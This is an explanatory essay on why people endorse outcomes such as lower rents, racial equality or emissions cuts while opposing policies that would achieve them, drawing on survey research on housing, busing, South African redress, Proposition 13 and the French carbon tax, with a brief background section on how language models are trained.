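# Wanting an outcome but opposing the means to it: the human findings, and whether language models inherit the pattern

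## When favouring an outcome and opposing the means is inconsistent

People often want an outcome but oppose a policy that would help to bring it about. Suppose a tenant wants rents in her city to fall, but signs a petition against the city's proposal to allow apartment buildings on streets that now have only houses, a change most economists would expect to lower rents. Whether she is confused or insincere depends on what else she believes and cares about. Political scientists, psychologists and economists have measured this pattern on subjects from racial equality to climate policy, and researchers have begun to look for it in language models, the systems behind chatbots.

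An *end* is an outcome that a person or a model says it wants, such as lower rents. A *means* is a policy or action that would make the end more likely, such as allowing more building. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), philosophers often count as a means anything that may help bring about an end, including a step that only removes an obstacle or has only some chance of working. Someone who endorses an end but opposes a means to it shows a *means-ends gap*. The term does not imply irrationality.

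### What a means is worth

Let v be the value the tenant puts on lower rents, p0 the chance she gives them without the policy, and p1 the chance she gives them with it. Let c be everything else she dislikes about the policy, on the same scale as v. The policy is then worth, to her,

(p1 − p0) × v − c

Say that v is 100 and c is 20. If she believes the policy would raise the chance of lower rents from 0.2 to 0.5, it is worth 0.3 × 100 − 20, or +10, and she should support it. If she believes it would raise the chance only from 0.2 to 0.3, it is worth 0.1 × 100 − 20, or −10. She is then right to oppose it, although she values lower rents as much as in the first case. She breaks even at a rise of 0.2, which is c divided by v.

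Caring more about the outcome may not be enough to make someone support the policy. If the policy raises the chance of lower rents by 0.1, a tenant who values lower rents at 150 still rates it at −5, and she would need a v above 200 to favour it. If she thinks the policy would backfire, caring more makes her oppose it more strongly: a fall in the chance from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the policy worth −30 at a v of 100 and −40 at a v of 200. Many people expect new housing to backfire in this way. In *The Folk Economics of Housing*, Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija (2025) surveyed residents of American cities and suburbs and found that a third to a half predicted that a large increase in their region's housing would raise prices or rents.

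The term p0 covers whatever would happen if the policy failed, including other policies. Suppose the tenant thinks that the city will cap rents if it drops the building plan, and that this would give her a 0.45 chance of what she wants. The building plan, which takes her to 0.5, now adds only 0.05 and is worth −15. She has a different means in mind, like the person in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example who intends to go to Alaska but declines to fly because going by sea is cheaper, which is not irrational. Her preference is common in housing. Elmendorf and colleagues report that more than 85 percent of their respondents backed rent control, while measures to allow more market-rate building drew some of the lowest support of any policy on their list. Few economists think rent caps work well, which is a reason to doubt the public's estimates but doesn't make a person who holds them inconsistent.

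### Five sources of a gap

The formula includes two reasons why someone might want an outcome but oppose a means to it, which are high costs and a small expected effect. It leaves out moral constraints, the way the questions were asked and real incoherence, which can also produce this pattern. In a single survey, all five can lead to the same answers, yes to the outcome and no to the policy, so telling them apart takes further evidence.

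Cost is the most familiar reason a person can consistently want an outcome and oppose the means to it. In another of the encyclopedia's Alaska cases, a person ought to take a job there and could fly, but the fare is more than the job would pay. Nall, Elmendorf and Oklobdzija (2022) point out that a new housing project may make its surroundings more attractive and so push up rents nearby, which gives a renter reason to want more homes across the city but oppose the project on her own street. A researcher can test whether cost explains the opposition by varying it while keeping the promised effect the same, for instance by proposing the same building a mile further away. If people then support the building, cost was the reason they opposed it.

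A low *efficacy belief*, meaning a low estimate of how much a means would raise the chance of the end, calls for a different test. Researchers can ask people what they expect the policy to do or, better still, change those expectations and see whether support follows. The housing researchers have done both. More than 55 percent of homeowners and 85 percent of renters said they would prefer lower prices and rents in their city, but only a quarter to a third of respondents thought a large regional increase in housing would lower them. The same public understood how supply affects car prices, with 85 percent saying that a shortage of new cars makes used ones more expensive.

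Elmendorf described the follow-up experiment in *Housing supply skepticism* (2025), an American Economic Association podcast interview. He and his coauthors gave randomly chosen people an explanation of how new housing frees up older homes for others when residents move into the new units. The explanation was a dry summary of economics papers, an analogy with the car market, or an advocacy group's video that compared housing to a cruel game of musical chairs. The explanations changed people's beliefs about prices and their support for policies that allow more building. The significant effects were 0.15 to 0.3 standard deviations, and the video was two to three times as effective as typical messages of this kind, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How to persuade to YIMBY?* (2024).

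So a change in efficacy beliefs can probably change support, but it is much less clear whether such beliefs explain existing opposition. In the original surveys, among people with an interest in lower prices, those who expected building to lower them were barely more favourable to it than the rest, with correlations from about zero to 0.2. People who took more than one survey also contradicted themselves on the housing question nearly as often as they would have by guessing. Elmendorf concludes that most people have no settled view of what new supply does. The formula describes a tenant with a low estimate of p1, but not one who has no estimate.

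A *moral constraint* is a rule against a kind of act that holds even when the act would produce a better result. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that one ought not to take a means to one's end if doing so would be "wicked or crazy". The Stanford entry describes a college that can improve its policy only by killing the old don who blocks every change. A large c can't represent such an objection, because a large enough v outweighs any c. Suppose the building plan requires the city to force an elderly owner out of her house. If the tenant adds 20 to c for this, then raising v to 1,000 leads her to support the plan even when it adds only 0.1 to the chance of success. If she holds a constraint against it, she opposes the plan however large v is. Researchers can therefore test for a constraint by raising the benefit, making success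 certain, and checking whether the opposition remains. But they can raise the stakes only so far before the question becomes absurd, and within that range a constraint and a very large c may be impossible to tell apart.

The gap between support for an outcome and support for the means may also come from the questionnaire. Agreeing that rents should fall may be easier than agreeing to a particular bill, even when a single attitude is behind both answers (the *threshold account*). People also sometimes rank two options one way under one form of question and the opposite way under another (a *preference reversal*). A gap of this sort should shrink or flip when researchers reword the questions without changing the policy, but that is hard to do. For example, Elmendorf and colleagues report that support for allowing more development rose by roughly 25 percentage points when they replaced "market-rate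 housing" with "subsidized affordable housing". Those words describe different buildings for different tenants, and the respondents had read the definitions, so the increase is little evidence of an effect of wording alone.

Philosophers define this kind of incoherence narrowly. On the account in the Stanford entry, a person is incoherent if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. A new doctoral student who knows that she must one day file the final paperwork need not intend to file it now, since she can trust herself to form the intention later. Joseph Raz took such cases to suggest that opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be very rare. The tenant does not meet the first two conditions, because she wishes for lower rents without intending to bring them about and can see other ways to lower them.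 Some philosophers find the definition too narrow and would include desires, as well as means that are useful but not necessary. On their broader view, she would be incoherent if she opposed the plan while granting that it raises the chance of lower rents from 0.2 to 0.5, keeping v at 100 and c at 20, and having no moral objection and no better plan in view.

A Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement lists three ways a person can resolve this inconsistency: intend the means, drop the end, or give up the belief that the means is needed. This suggests testing people by showing them the conflict and seeing whether they do any of the three.

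Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran such a test on choices between small money lotteries. They first offered subjects rules that would choose on their behalf, such as transitivity, which gives you A over C if you pick A over B and B over C. Subjects accepted the six standard rules about 85 percent of the time and deliberately opposite rules only about 10 percent of the time, so they were not agreeing to everything. The subjects then made their own choices and often broke the rules they had accepted. When shown the contradiction, they changed their choices in 47 percent of cases, gave up the rule in 13 percent, and left the contradiction unresolved in just over a third.

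The result has held up only in part. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and repeated the experiment for one of the rules with 451 people. They found that people treat violations of two of the six rules as mistakes, namely transitivity and the rule that dropping an option you did not choose should not alter your choice. They found no such evidence for the other four, and suggest that people may fail to recognise a violation of a harder rule even when someone points it out. So a revision is decent evidence that the first answer was a mistake, but a refusal to revise could reflect either a considered view or a failure to see the point. Lotteries for thirty dollars or less are also very different from housing policy, but a pollster could still show the tenant her two answers and ask whether she would like to change either.

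### Opposing a policy and failing to act

The tenant's gap is between a judgement about an end and a judgement about a policy. Psychologists have spent longer studying a different gap, between intention and behaviour. *From Intention to Enactment* (2026) followed Chinese undergraduates who intended to exercise regularly, and at follow-up more than a third did not report doing so. These students had no objection to exercise. Those who had planned when and how to exercise, or had made it a habit, were more likely to succeed.

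The link between intending and doing is moderate at best. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies of exercise with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41, meaning that intention accounts for about 17 percent of the variation in behaviour. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, give 18 to 23 percent across a broad range of behaviours. They add that when experiments change people's intentions by a medium-to-large amount, behaviour changes by a small-to-medium amount. Forgetfulness, habit and weak planning can explain why a student stays on the sofa, but not why a tenant makes the effort to sign a petition.

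### Majorities and individuals

Polls often find that most people want an outcome and most oppose the means to it. The two majorities can be largely different people, though readers conclude that the public contradicts itself. If 60 of 100 residents want lower rents and 60 oppose the building plan, at least 20 must hold both views, and as many as 60 may. If the pollster reports percentages only of people with an opinion, there may be no overlap. Suppose that 40 residents want lower rents, 30 do not, and 30 don't know, while 40 oppose the plan, 30 support it, and 30 don't know. Among those with an opinion on each question, 57 percent want lower rents and 57 percent oppose the plan. But the 40 who want lower rents could be the plan's 30 supporters and 10 of the people undecided about it, so that nobody holds both views.

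A group can look inconsistent even when every member is consistent. For example, 90 residents might fall into three groups of 30. The first wants lower rents, expects the plan to lower them, and supports it. The second wants lower rents but doubts the plan would lower them, so it opposes the plan. The third expects the plan to lower rents but opposes it because it does not want lower rents. Separate majorities of 60 to 30 then want lower rents, believe the plan would bring them, and vote against it. Theorists of collective choice call this the discursive dilemma. Showing that individuals are inconsistent therefore requires each person's answers to all the questions.

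### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, called a token. In *pretraining*, it learns to do this from an enormous body of text, most of it traditionally written by people. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a text in almost any style but is generally "not yet suited" to practical applications, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). For example, a base model given a question may well continue with more questions.

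*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes two common steps. In instruction tuning, the model learns to follow instructions. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes different forms of preference tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model scores answers, and developers adjust the language model until it produces answers that score well. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a scoring model. Some developers also write principles for the assistant and train it to follow them.

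The phrase "human text" fits recent models less well than older ones. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) trained four of its six open models on 22 trillion tokens each. The team used its own pipelines to produce roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining, much of it written by other language models. Some of that text consists of conversations with an AI assistant, rendered as plain documents. The team also added a mid-training stage between the other two stages, which keeps the prediction task but uses more carefully chosen data.

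Researchers compare a base model with its post-trained version to find out which stage produced a behaviour. *Represented but misread* (2026) did this for six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). For three of them, the developers had released a copy after each step of post-training, which made it possible to follow the change between steps. A pattern already in the base model cannot have come from that model's own post-training, but it could still have come from another assistant's post-training if the pretraining data was like the K2 Team's.

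## Accepting a principle and rejecting the policies that implement it

In the 1950s many political theorists believed that a democracy could survive only if its citizens agreed on its basic principles. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, tested whether Americans did agree. They interviewed a random one percent of registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7 and 98.0 percent agreed with each of five general statements, such as that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy. The same people did not reach 90 percent agreement on any of ten concrete cases. Majorities in both cities wanted only taxpayers to vote in referendums on tax-funded projects, and majorities would have stopped a legally elected Communist mayor from taking office.

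Herbert McClosky reported a similar pattern from a national sample in 1964. Delegates to the party conventions agreed with one another about concrete cases more than ordinary voters did. In Prothro and Grigg's two cities, the highly educated gave the most democratic answers to every question, but 76 percent of them in Ann Arbor and 82 percent in Tallahassee would have barred non-taxpayers from voting in those referendums.

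These answers are harder to defend than those of the tenant who wants lower rents but opposes new apartments. New apartments are a means to lower rents, whereas letting a non-taxpayer vote is an instance of political equality. A person who says that every citizen should have an equal say and then excludes some citizens contradicts herself, unless she took the general statement to allow exceptions, as people often do. But someone can accept racial equality and reject a particular job-training scheme without contradiction, because the scheme is a means to equality. The *principle-implementation gap*, which is accepting a principle while rejecting policies meant to put it into practice, usually concerns means like this scheme. Racial equality is the best-documented case.

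### White Americans and racial equality

In the early 1940s, 68 percent of white Americans said Black and white children should go to separate schools. By 1995, 96 percent said they should go to the same schools. *Racial Attitudes and Relations at the Close of the Twentieth Century* (Bobo 2001) takes these figures from a series that Howard Schuman and colleagues assembled for their book *Racial Attitudes in America*. Smith and Sheatsley report that support for equal treatment in jobs and public transport also rose, from under 45 percent in the early 1940s to well over 70 percent by 1970. Pollsters then dropped the questions because too few people still opposed equal treatment.

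White support for government action was much lower and followed a different trend. In Schuman and colleagues' series, support for the federal government ensuring that white and Black children attended the same schools fell from about four in ten in 1964 to about a quarter in 1978. Busing meant taking children to schools outside their neighbourhood to make each school racially mixed. Fewer than one white American in five favoured it in the 1970s, and about a third did by the mid-1990s. If 96 percent accepted integrated schools and about two thirds rejected busing, most white Americans must have held both views.

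Mary Jackman found in 1978 that white Americans with more schooling were more likely to favour integration in principle but hardly more likely to want the government to bring it about.

The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap. The question about federal action offered the alternative that officials should "stay out of this area, as it is not their business". Someone could choose that answer because she distrusted Washington and still want her own town to integrate its schools. The phrase "the same schools" can also mean either an end to legal segregation or classrooms that are actually mixed. Bobo shows that white parents were less willing to send their children to a school as the share of Black pupils rose from a few to half to more than half. Many of them had probably accepted only the end of legal segregation.

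More recent figures come from the General Social Survey, which has asked national samples of Americans many of the same questions for decades. *Prejudice, Bigotry, and Support for Compensatory Interventions to Address Black–White Inequalities* (Morgan, 2022) pooled the survey's answers from 2014 to 2018. Two thirds of white respondents said that Black people should get no special favours to help them overcome prejudice, and half did not think the government had a special obligation to raise Black living standards. White support for such measures has grown since 2012, and the replacement of older generations does not fully explain the growth.

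Not every measure has moved this way. Krysan and Moberg (2016) update Schuman's series, using only questions that pollsters have asked at least three times over at least ten years. Moberg, Krysan and Christianson (2019) describe dramatic gains on some questions and stagnation or growing negativity on others.

### The gap in South Africa

*Intergroup Contact and Attitudes Toward the Principle and Practice of Racial Equality* (Dixon, Durrheim and Tredoux, 2007) looked for the same gap in South Africa, where the government had been trying to redistribute jobs, education and land since the end of apartheid. Interviewers called randomly generated mobile numbers and spoke to 1,556 Black and 361 white people. In each of the three areas, they asked about a principle, a compensatory policy and a preferential policy. In education, for example, the principle was desegregated schooling, the compensatory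 policy was extra education for people whom apartheid had disadvantaged, and the preferential policy was quotas.

Few white respondents opposed the principles. Their opposition to the policies was about 27 percentage points higher on average, and they opposed preferential policies more than compensatory ones. Among Black respondents the difference was about 6 points and came from the preferential policies. They opposed the compensatory policies no more than the principles, within the margin of error.

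The researchers also asked how often respondents had conversations and friendships with people of the other race. More contact was associated with less opposition to the policies among white respondents and more opposition among Black respondents. Both associations were weak, and a single survey can't establish whether contact changed people's views or people with certain views sought contact. Dixon, Durrheim and colleagues (2010), in *Challenging the Stubborn Core of Opposition to Equality*, surveyed 794 white South Africans and again found that those with more and better contact were more supportive. Lower prejudice, a weaker sense of threat and different views of what was fair each accounted for part of the link.

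*The Principle-Implementation Gap in Attitudes Towards Racial Equality* (Dixon, Durrheim and Thomae, 2017), a review of the field, proposes that researchers look beyond white Americans, study the views of disadvantaged and advantaged groups in relation to each other, and find out how ordinary people explain and justify the gap. Above all, it proposes that they ask how a society changes when most of its citizens want equality but often reject the means to it. The usual answer is to reduce prejudice, and the review weighs the strengths and limits of that approach. The 2007 survey suggests one limit. Contact was associated with more support for redress among white respondents but less among Black respondents, so more contact might bring the two groups' opinions closer without producing much more support overall.

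Opposition to South Africa's empowerment rules now extends well beyond white people. Polity's *Most South Africans want empowerment policy ended, study finds* (2025) reports that 54 percent of the population wants to phase out the rules, which press companies to bring Black South Africans into ownership and management. White people are less than a tenth of the population, so they can be only a small part of that majority. Yet in HSRC's *Generation by generation, South Africans are rethinking restitution*, 63 percent of the youngest adults agreed in 2025 that all white South Africans should act to repair the damage of the past, up 13 points since 2016. At least some opponents of the company rules may therefore object only to this way of making amends.

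### Principles and policies on matched scales

The gap between principle and policy is hard to measure when one question offers two answers and another offers four. In *Principle-Policy and Principle-Personal Gaps in Americans' Diversity Attitudes*, Rajasekar, Stewart and Hartmann (2024) tried to solve this with two scales, each built from five questions and scored from 0 to 15. The principle scale covers topics such as valuing racial diversity and treating everyone equally. The policy scale covers special consideration for African Americans in hiring and admissions, economic assistance, affirmative action and the enforcement of anti-discrimination law.

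In a national survey from early 2014, respondents averaged 12.06 on the principle scale and 5.25 on the policy scale. Among the 2,297 people with scores on both, the average gap was 6.80 points. It was 7.45 for white respondents, 6.40 for Hispanic respondents and 4.66 for Black respondents. Strong Republicans averaged 8.02 and strong Democrats 5.77, so the gap is common well outside the groups that scholars have studied most.

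However, the two scales may not have the same units, even though they have the same endpoints. Respondents scored 3 points on equal treatment if they called it very important. They scored 3 points on affirmative action only if they supported it and gave "maximizing diversity" as their reason. Those who supported it for the sake of equal access scored 2, and those with no opinion scored 0, the same as opponents.

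Another policy question was whether preferential treatment violates equal opportunity. The belief that equal treatment rules out preferences is consistent, but it raises a person's score on the first scale and lowers it on the second. The 6.80 points are good evidence that Americans like the general statements much more than the policies, but they don't measure how inconsistent Americans are.

People who endorse diversity may also want different things from it. In *The New Principle-Practice Gap*, Williams and Cox (2020) asked 311 people, mostly Stanford alumni and parents of Stanford students, whether diversity was an important goal for organisations. They then described a Black man whom an employer had passed over for promotion and asked whether he should get it. Many participants called diversity important, but few recommended promoting him. Those who valued diversity because of workplace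 inequality were more likely to recommend it than those who valued diversity because it improves results. Promoting him may not have served the second group's goal.

### Prejudice, threat and principle

Scholars have argued for decades about why white Americans who accept equality oppose these policies. One explanation is that open bigotry became unacceptable after the civil rights movement, but prejudice survived indirectly in the belief that Black people demand too much and try too little. Researchers call this symbolic racism or racial resentment. David Sears and colleagues tested the explanation in 1997 with three national surveys and one from Los Angeles. In a passage Bobo quotes, they concluded that white opposition to racially targeted policies does not come mainly from nonracial considerations.

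The evidence that racial resentment explains opposition to these policies consists of correlations, which are hard to interpret because of how resentment is usually measured. The measure includes a question on whether Black people should overcome prejudice without special favours, which Morgan treats as a question about policy. To the extent that he is right, resentment and policy views correlate because they partly measure the same opinion. More direct questions about prejudice avoid this problem. In Morgan's data, 31 percent of white respondents rated Black people as lazier than white people, and some others may have hidden such views from the interviewer. Prejudice is common enough to explain much of the opposition, though not all of it.

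Cause and effect may also run the other way, with dislike of a policy making some people more willing to express a stereotype. *The Scar of Race* (1993), by Paul Sniderman and Thomas Piazza, describes an experiment that changed only the order of the questions. White respondents who had just answered a question about affirmative action were more likely to call Black people irresponsible or lazy than those who had not yet heard it.

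Another explanation is that white people are protecting their own position. The evidence that they are protecting a personal stake is weak. In 1979 Sears, Hensler and Speer found that white parents with children in schools that busing might affect were not much more opposed to it than other white people. Rajasekar and colleagues likewise found no clear link between the gap and whether a person's finances had worsened. But white people with nothing to lose personally may still worry about white people as a group. The South African surveys fit this idea better. Opposition was strongest to preferential policies, which give Black people places or land that white people might otherwise have, and a sense of threat partly accounted for the link between contact and policy views.

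In Rajasekar and colleagues' American survey, people who felt less threatened by other racial groups had a larger gap between their support for the principle and their support for the policies. This seems to count against group threat as an explanation for the gap, but it probably results from subtracting one score from the other. People who feel threatened may reject both the principle and the policies, and so have no gap. A study that measures only the gap will therefore miss the firmest opponents of equality.

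Sniderman and his colleagues favour a third explanation, that many white people object on principle to government intervention or to treating racial groups differently. In *Reaching Beyond Race* (1997), Sniderman and Edward Carmines deny that prejudice is a primary source of opposition to affirmative action. City Journal's *The New Politics of Race* criticises some scholars for treating such opposition as proof of bigotry in itself, which would settle the argument by definition.

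There is better evidence that people object to group preferences than that they object to government. Both Black and white South Africans opposed preferential policies more than they opposed the principle of equality, and Black Americans also had a gap between principle and policy. But Morgan finds that more white adults oppose help for Black Americans than would be expected from their general beliefs about the government's role in promoting equal opportunity, so who receives the help seems to matter.

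### Changing who benefits

Researchers can test why people oppose a programme by describing the same programme to everyone and changing only the people it helps. Someone who objects to government aid should oppose the programme whoever benefits. Someone who objects to racial preferences should oppose a programme reserved for white people as much as one reserved for Black people, while someone prejudiced against Black people should oppose only the second.

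In 1991 Sniderman and colleagues asked Californians how much help the government should give a laid-off worker, whom they described to some people as Black and to others as white. Conservatives were at least as willing to help the Black worker as the white one. This is some evidence against the view that conservative opposition to racial policies is mostly disguised prejudice, although helping a single worker in trouble differs from supporting a programme for a whole group.

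Stanley Feldman and Leonie Huddy (2005) ran a closer test with white residents of New York State. They asked about a proposed college scholarship programme and varied the race and class of the students who would benefit. Liberals high in racial resentment were especially opposed when the students were Black, while conservatives high in resentment were more opposed than other conservatives whatever the students' race. The same answers to the resentment questions may therefore reflect prejudice in some people and a general dislike of such programmes in others, which would help explain why both sides of the debate can find support in the surveys.

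Other studies replace race with income as the criterion for affirmative action. Support usually rises. In Brazil, Santos and Queiroz (2010) reported 65 percent support for race-based affirmative action and 87 percent when the beneficiaries were people on low incomes. But this changes the policy itself, because a poor white student qualifies only for the income-based programme and a middle-class Black student only for the race-based one. The 22-point rise could come from prejudice, self-interest or a belief that need is the fairer test, so it does little to separate these explanations.

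### One attitude behind two answers

All of these explanations assume that the gap needs a special motive. The psychologist Donald Campbell questioned that assumption in 1963 while discussing a 1934 study by the sociologist Richard LaPiere. LaPiere had travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. About six months later, LaPiere wrote to ask the businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, and more than 90 percent of the 128 that answered said no. Many psychologists took this as evidence that attitudes do not predict behaviour.

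Campbell argued that it takes very little prejudice to turn away an imaginary guest by letter and much more to turn away a polite couple standing at the desk, so a mildly prejudiced owner would do the first and not the second. Only an owner who welcomed Chinese guests by letter but refused the couple in person would be inconsistent, and since only one place refused the couple, there was at most one such owner. Prothro and Grigg found something similar in Tallahassee, where 42 percent of voters said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, yet white residents had made no effort to stop a Black candidate who campaigned for the office a few months earlier.

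Florian Kaiser and colleagues revived Campbell's idea in 2010, using a formula from educational testing called the Rasch model. The model treats agreeing with a statement like passing an exam question, so that success depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Let θ be the strength of a person's attitude, such as her commitment to racial equality, and let δ be how hard a statement is to agree with. Then

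P(agree) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ))

A person with θ = 0 has an 88 percent chance of agreeing with an easy principle (δ = −2) and a 27 percent chance of agreeing with a hard policy (δ = 1). On the threshold account, then, one attitude can produce a 61-point gap without hypocrisy or a hidden motive.

The model also predicts which combinations of answers should be common. If her two answers are otherwise independent, there is a 64 percent chance that she accepts the principle and rejects the policy, and a 3 percent chance of the reverse. If θ rises from 0 to 2, agreement with the principle rises by only 10 points, to 98 percent, while agreement with the policy rises by 46 points, to 73 percent. Two groups that differ in only one attitude can therefore look almost identical on the principle and very different on the policy.

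Dixon, Durrheim and Tredoux found roughly this when they compared Black and white South Africans. The same mechanism could explain why white Americans' support for compensatory measures has grown since 2012, after nearly all of them had come to accept the principle. The results on schools with a few, half or mostly Black pupils also fit this mechanism, but they don't test it. Interviewers asked about the next, larger share only if a parent had not objected to the smaller one, so almost no parent could object to a smaller share and accept a larger one.

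Some findings don't fit the idea that a single attitude underlies support for both the principle and the policy. If white Americans were just becoming more committed to integration between 1964 and 1978, support for federal action on schools should have risen along with support for the principle, but it fell. The policy may have become harder to accept once federal action came to mean busing, in northern cities as well as the South. That explanation is reasonable, but it relies on a change in what the policy meant to people. Jackman's result also doesn't fit, because if education strengthens a single attitude, it should raise support for the policy as well as the principle.

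Free speech is another counterexample. In 2024 more than 90 percent of Americans across the political spectrum called it an essential part of being American, according to More in Common's *How Americans View Free Speech*. But Americans divide over particular cases, according to polls collected in WashU's campus free speech toolkit. Among Democrats, 73 percent support kneeling or turning away during the national anthem, compared with 35 percent of Republicans. For protests against certifying the 2020 election, the figures are 39 and 73 percent. If these answers depended only on how much people valued free speech, the party that valued it more would be more permissive in both cases. People are evidently judging the message as well as the right to express it.

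Rajasekar and colleagues' principle and policy scales correlate at only 0.30, which also suggests that they measure more than one attitude. Adjusting for the unreliability of each scale with the standard formula raises the correlation to about 0.43, still far below what one shared attitude would produce. Commitment to the principle is probably one of several things that affect how people judge the policies.

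The threshold account also doesn't explain why a policy is hard to accept. A high δ could reflect the policy's cost, a moral objection, dislike of the people it helps or doubt that it would work. The surveys in this tradition have measured prejudice in great detail, but their questions about busing, quotas and affirmative action did not ask whether respondents expected the policy to produce the equality they said they wanted. Without that answer, nobody can distinguish a white parent who opposed busing because she didn't want integrated schools from one who thought white families would move away and leave the schools as segregated as before.

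## Wanting the benefit while refusing the cost

In June 1978 about two thirds of California's voters approved Proposition 13, which cut property taxes sharply and limited later increases. Jack Citrin examined opinion surveys from the time in *Do People Want Something for Nothing?* (1979) and found that Californians wanted lower taxes but did not want cuts to most of the services those taxes paid for. Welfare was the main exception.

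People can consistently want both lower taxes and more spending on services if they think the government wastes money, as many of these voters did. Suppose a state collects 100 in taxes and wastes 20. If it ended the waste, it could cut taxes by 10 and spend 10 more on services. These voters may have badly misjudged the amount of waste, but that doesn't mean they were refusing to pay for what they wanted. Others may have wanted richer people to pay, which is also consistent. People who want a benefit but oppose the means of paying for it may object to the cost itself, or they may doubt that the means would work or share the cost fairly.

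Asking about taxes and services in separate questions also makes people more likely to say they want both lower taxes and more services. In *The "More for Less" Paradox* (1985), Susan Welch asked Nebraskans who wanted more spending on a service how they would pay for it. Most would accept higher taxes or fees, or would take the money from something else. In *Individuals, Institutions, and Public Preferences over Public Finance* (1998), John Mark Hansen used a national survey that asked people to choose between goals, such as more domestic spending and lower taxes. Most people gave consistent answers, few wanted benefits without costs, and people tended to prefer the existing budget to the alternatives.

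Showing people what government costs them has less effect than making them choose. In 2014, the British government began sending taxpayers a yearly summary of how their taxes were spent. Barnes, Feller, Haselswerdt and Porter (2018), in *Information, Knowledge, and Attitudes*, found that people learned something about the budget from the summary but changed their opinions little.

Carbon tax researchers have been able to check whether a particular voter was right about what a policy would cost her, which was not possible in any of these surveys.

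### Broad support for climate action

A carbon tax charges for the carbon dioxide released by burning fuel, which makes petrol and gas heating more expensive and gives people a reason to use less. Most economists consider it one of the cheapest ways to cut emissions. It is also one of the least popular, although the public almost everywhere says it wants emissions to fall.

The broadest evidence of that wish comes from a survey of nearly 130,000 people that Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk published in 2024. Its nationally representative samples covered 125 countries with 92 percent of the world's population, according to the project's website, *Global Climate Change Survey*, which is run by the labour economics institute IZA. IZA's summary, *Broad majority of global population supports climate action*, reports that 89 percent wanted more political action and 69 percent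 said they would give one percent of their income to fight climate change. People could also offer less than one percent or nothing, as a chart in Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated* shows.

Saying yes to an interviewer is free, so the 69 percent probably overstates how many people would pay. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with how people have received actual carbon taxes. For *Fighting Climate Change*, Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2025) surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries. In each country, at least three quarters agreed that climate change is an important problem and that their government should fight it. Yet in the high-income countries, only 38 percent supported a carbon tax that returned the money to households in equal payments.

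### A French tax that would have paid most people back

France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 at €7 per tonne of carbon dioxide. By 2018 it had reached €44.60, and the government planned to raise it to €86.20 by 2022. Most of the extra revenue went into the general budget. In November 2018 hundreds of thousands of people in yellow vests began blocking roundabouts and toll stations to protest fuel prices, and the government froze the tax.

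A few months later, Douenne and Fabre (2020), in *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, asked 3,002 French people about a different kind of carbon tax, which economists call a tax and dividend. It would add €50 per tonne, and the government would share out all the revenue equally, at €110 a year for each adult. Petrol would cost 11 cents more per litre, so a couple receiving €220 and paying the tax only on petrol would lose money only if they burned more than 2,000 litres a year. Gas or oil heating would lower that limit, but electricity was exempt. Richer households use more energy, so the plan would on average leave poorer households better off.

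Ten percent of respondents approved of the plan and 70 percent disapproved. The researchers used official surveys of household spending to estimate that 70 percent of households would gain money. Only 14 percent of respondents thought theirs would, while 64 percent expected to lose and the rest expected no difference. The average household would gain €24 a year per consumption unit, a measure that adjusts for household size, but the average respondent expected to lose €89.

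The researchers checked whether people were allowing for the inconvenience of driving less or living in a colder house. They assumed that nobody would cut their fuel use at all, which gives the largest loss a household could suffer. On that assumption, 77 percent of respondents were still too pessimistic.

Even the loss people expected was small compared with the one percent of income that most people worldwide say they would give. For someone with an income of €20,000 a year, one percent is €200, more than twice the average expected loss. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different surveys and the 69 percent is a global average. But it suggests that many French respondents were unwilling to bear even a modest cost for this tax, and their doubts about its effects may be why. Only 17 percent thought it would be effective in reducing pollution and fighting climate change,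 while 66 percent thought it would not. Only 19 percent thought it would benefit the poorest households.

The doubt about poorer households was a mistake, since those households would gain the most. The doubt about the climate is more defensible. Respondents estimated how much French people would cut their fuel use if prices rose, and their answers were close to the economists' for transport and somewhat too high for heating. They apparently understood that the tax would reduce driving but thought the reduction would be too small to matter. Douenne and Fabre calculate that the tax would lower French emissions by 5.7 million tonnes a year, which is 0.8 percent of the national total and about 0.01 percent of the world's. Someone who calls that ineffective against climate change may have understood the tax correctly. She might still be wrong to oppose it, since any one country's measure looks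 small on a global scale and the total reduction depends on many such measures.

### How people took the corrections

The researchers then told most respondents whether a household like theirs would gain or lose, based on their heating, home size and driving. They added that such predictions are right five times out of six, a figure they had checked on separate data. If everyone had accepted the prediction at face value, about 83 percent of answers should have agreed with it, but only 39 percent did.

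People accepted bad news far more often than good news. Among those who had expected to lose, 12 percent changed their minds when they learned that they would probably gain, compared with 82 percent of the much smaller group who had expected to gain and learned that they would probably lose. Little of this resistance can be explained by people knowing things about their own homes that a short questionnaire misses. For households with large gains or losses, the prediction was right 99 percent of the time, and they resisted good news just as often.

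Other corrections also failed. Telling people that scientists agree a carbon tax would reduce pollution raised the share who thought it might work by about 5 percentage points. Telling them that the plan would help the poorest had no effect overall, but it made those who had most misjudged their own gains 13 points more likely to think the plan would hurt the poor.

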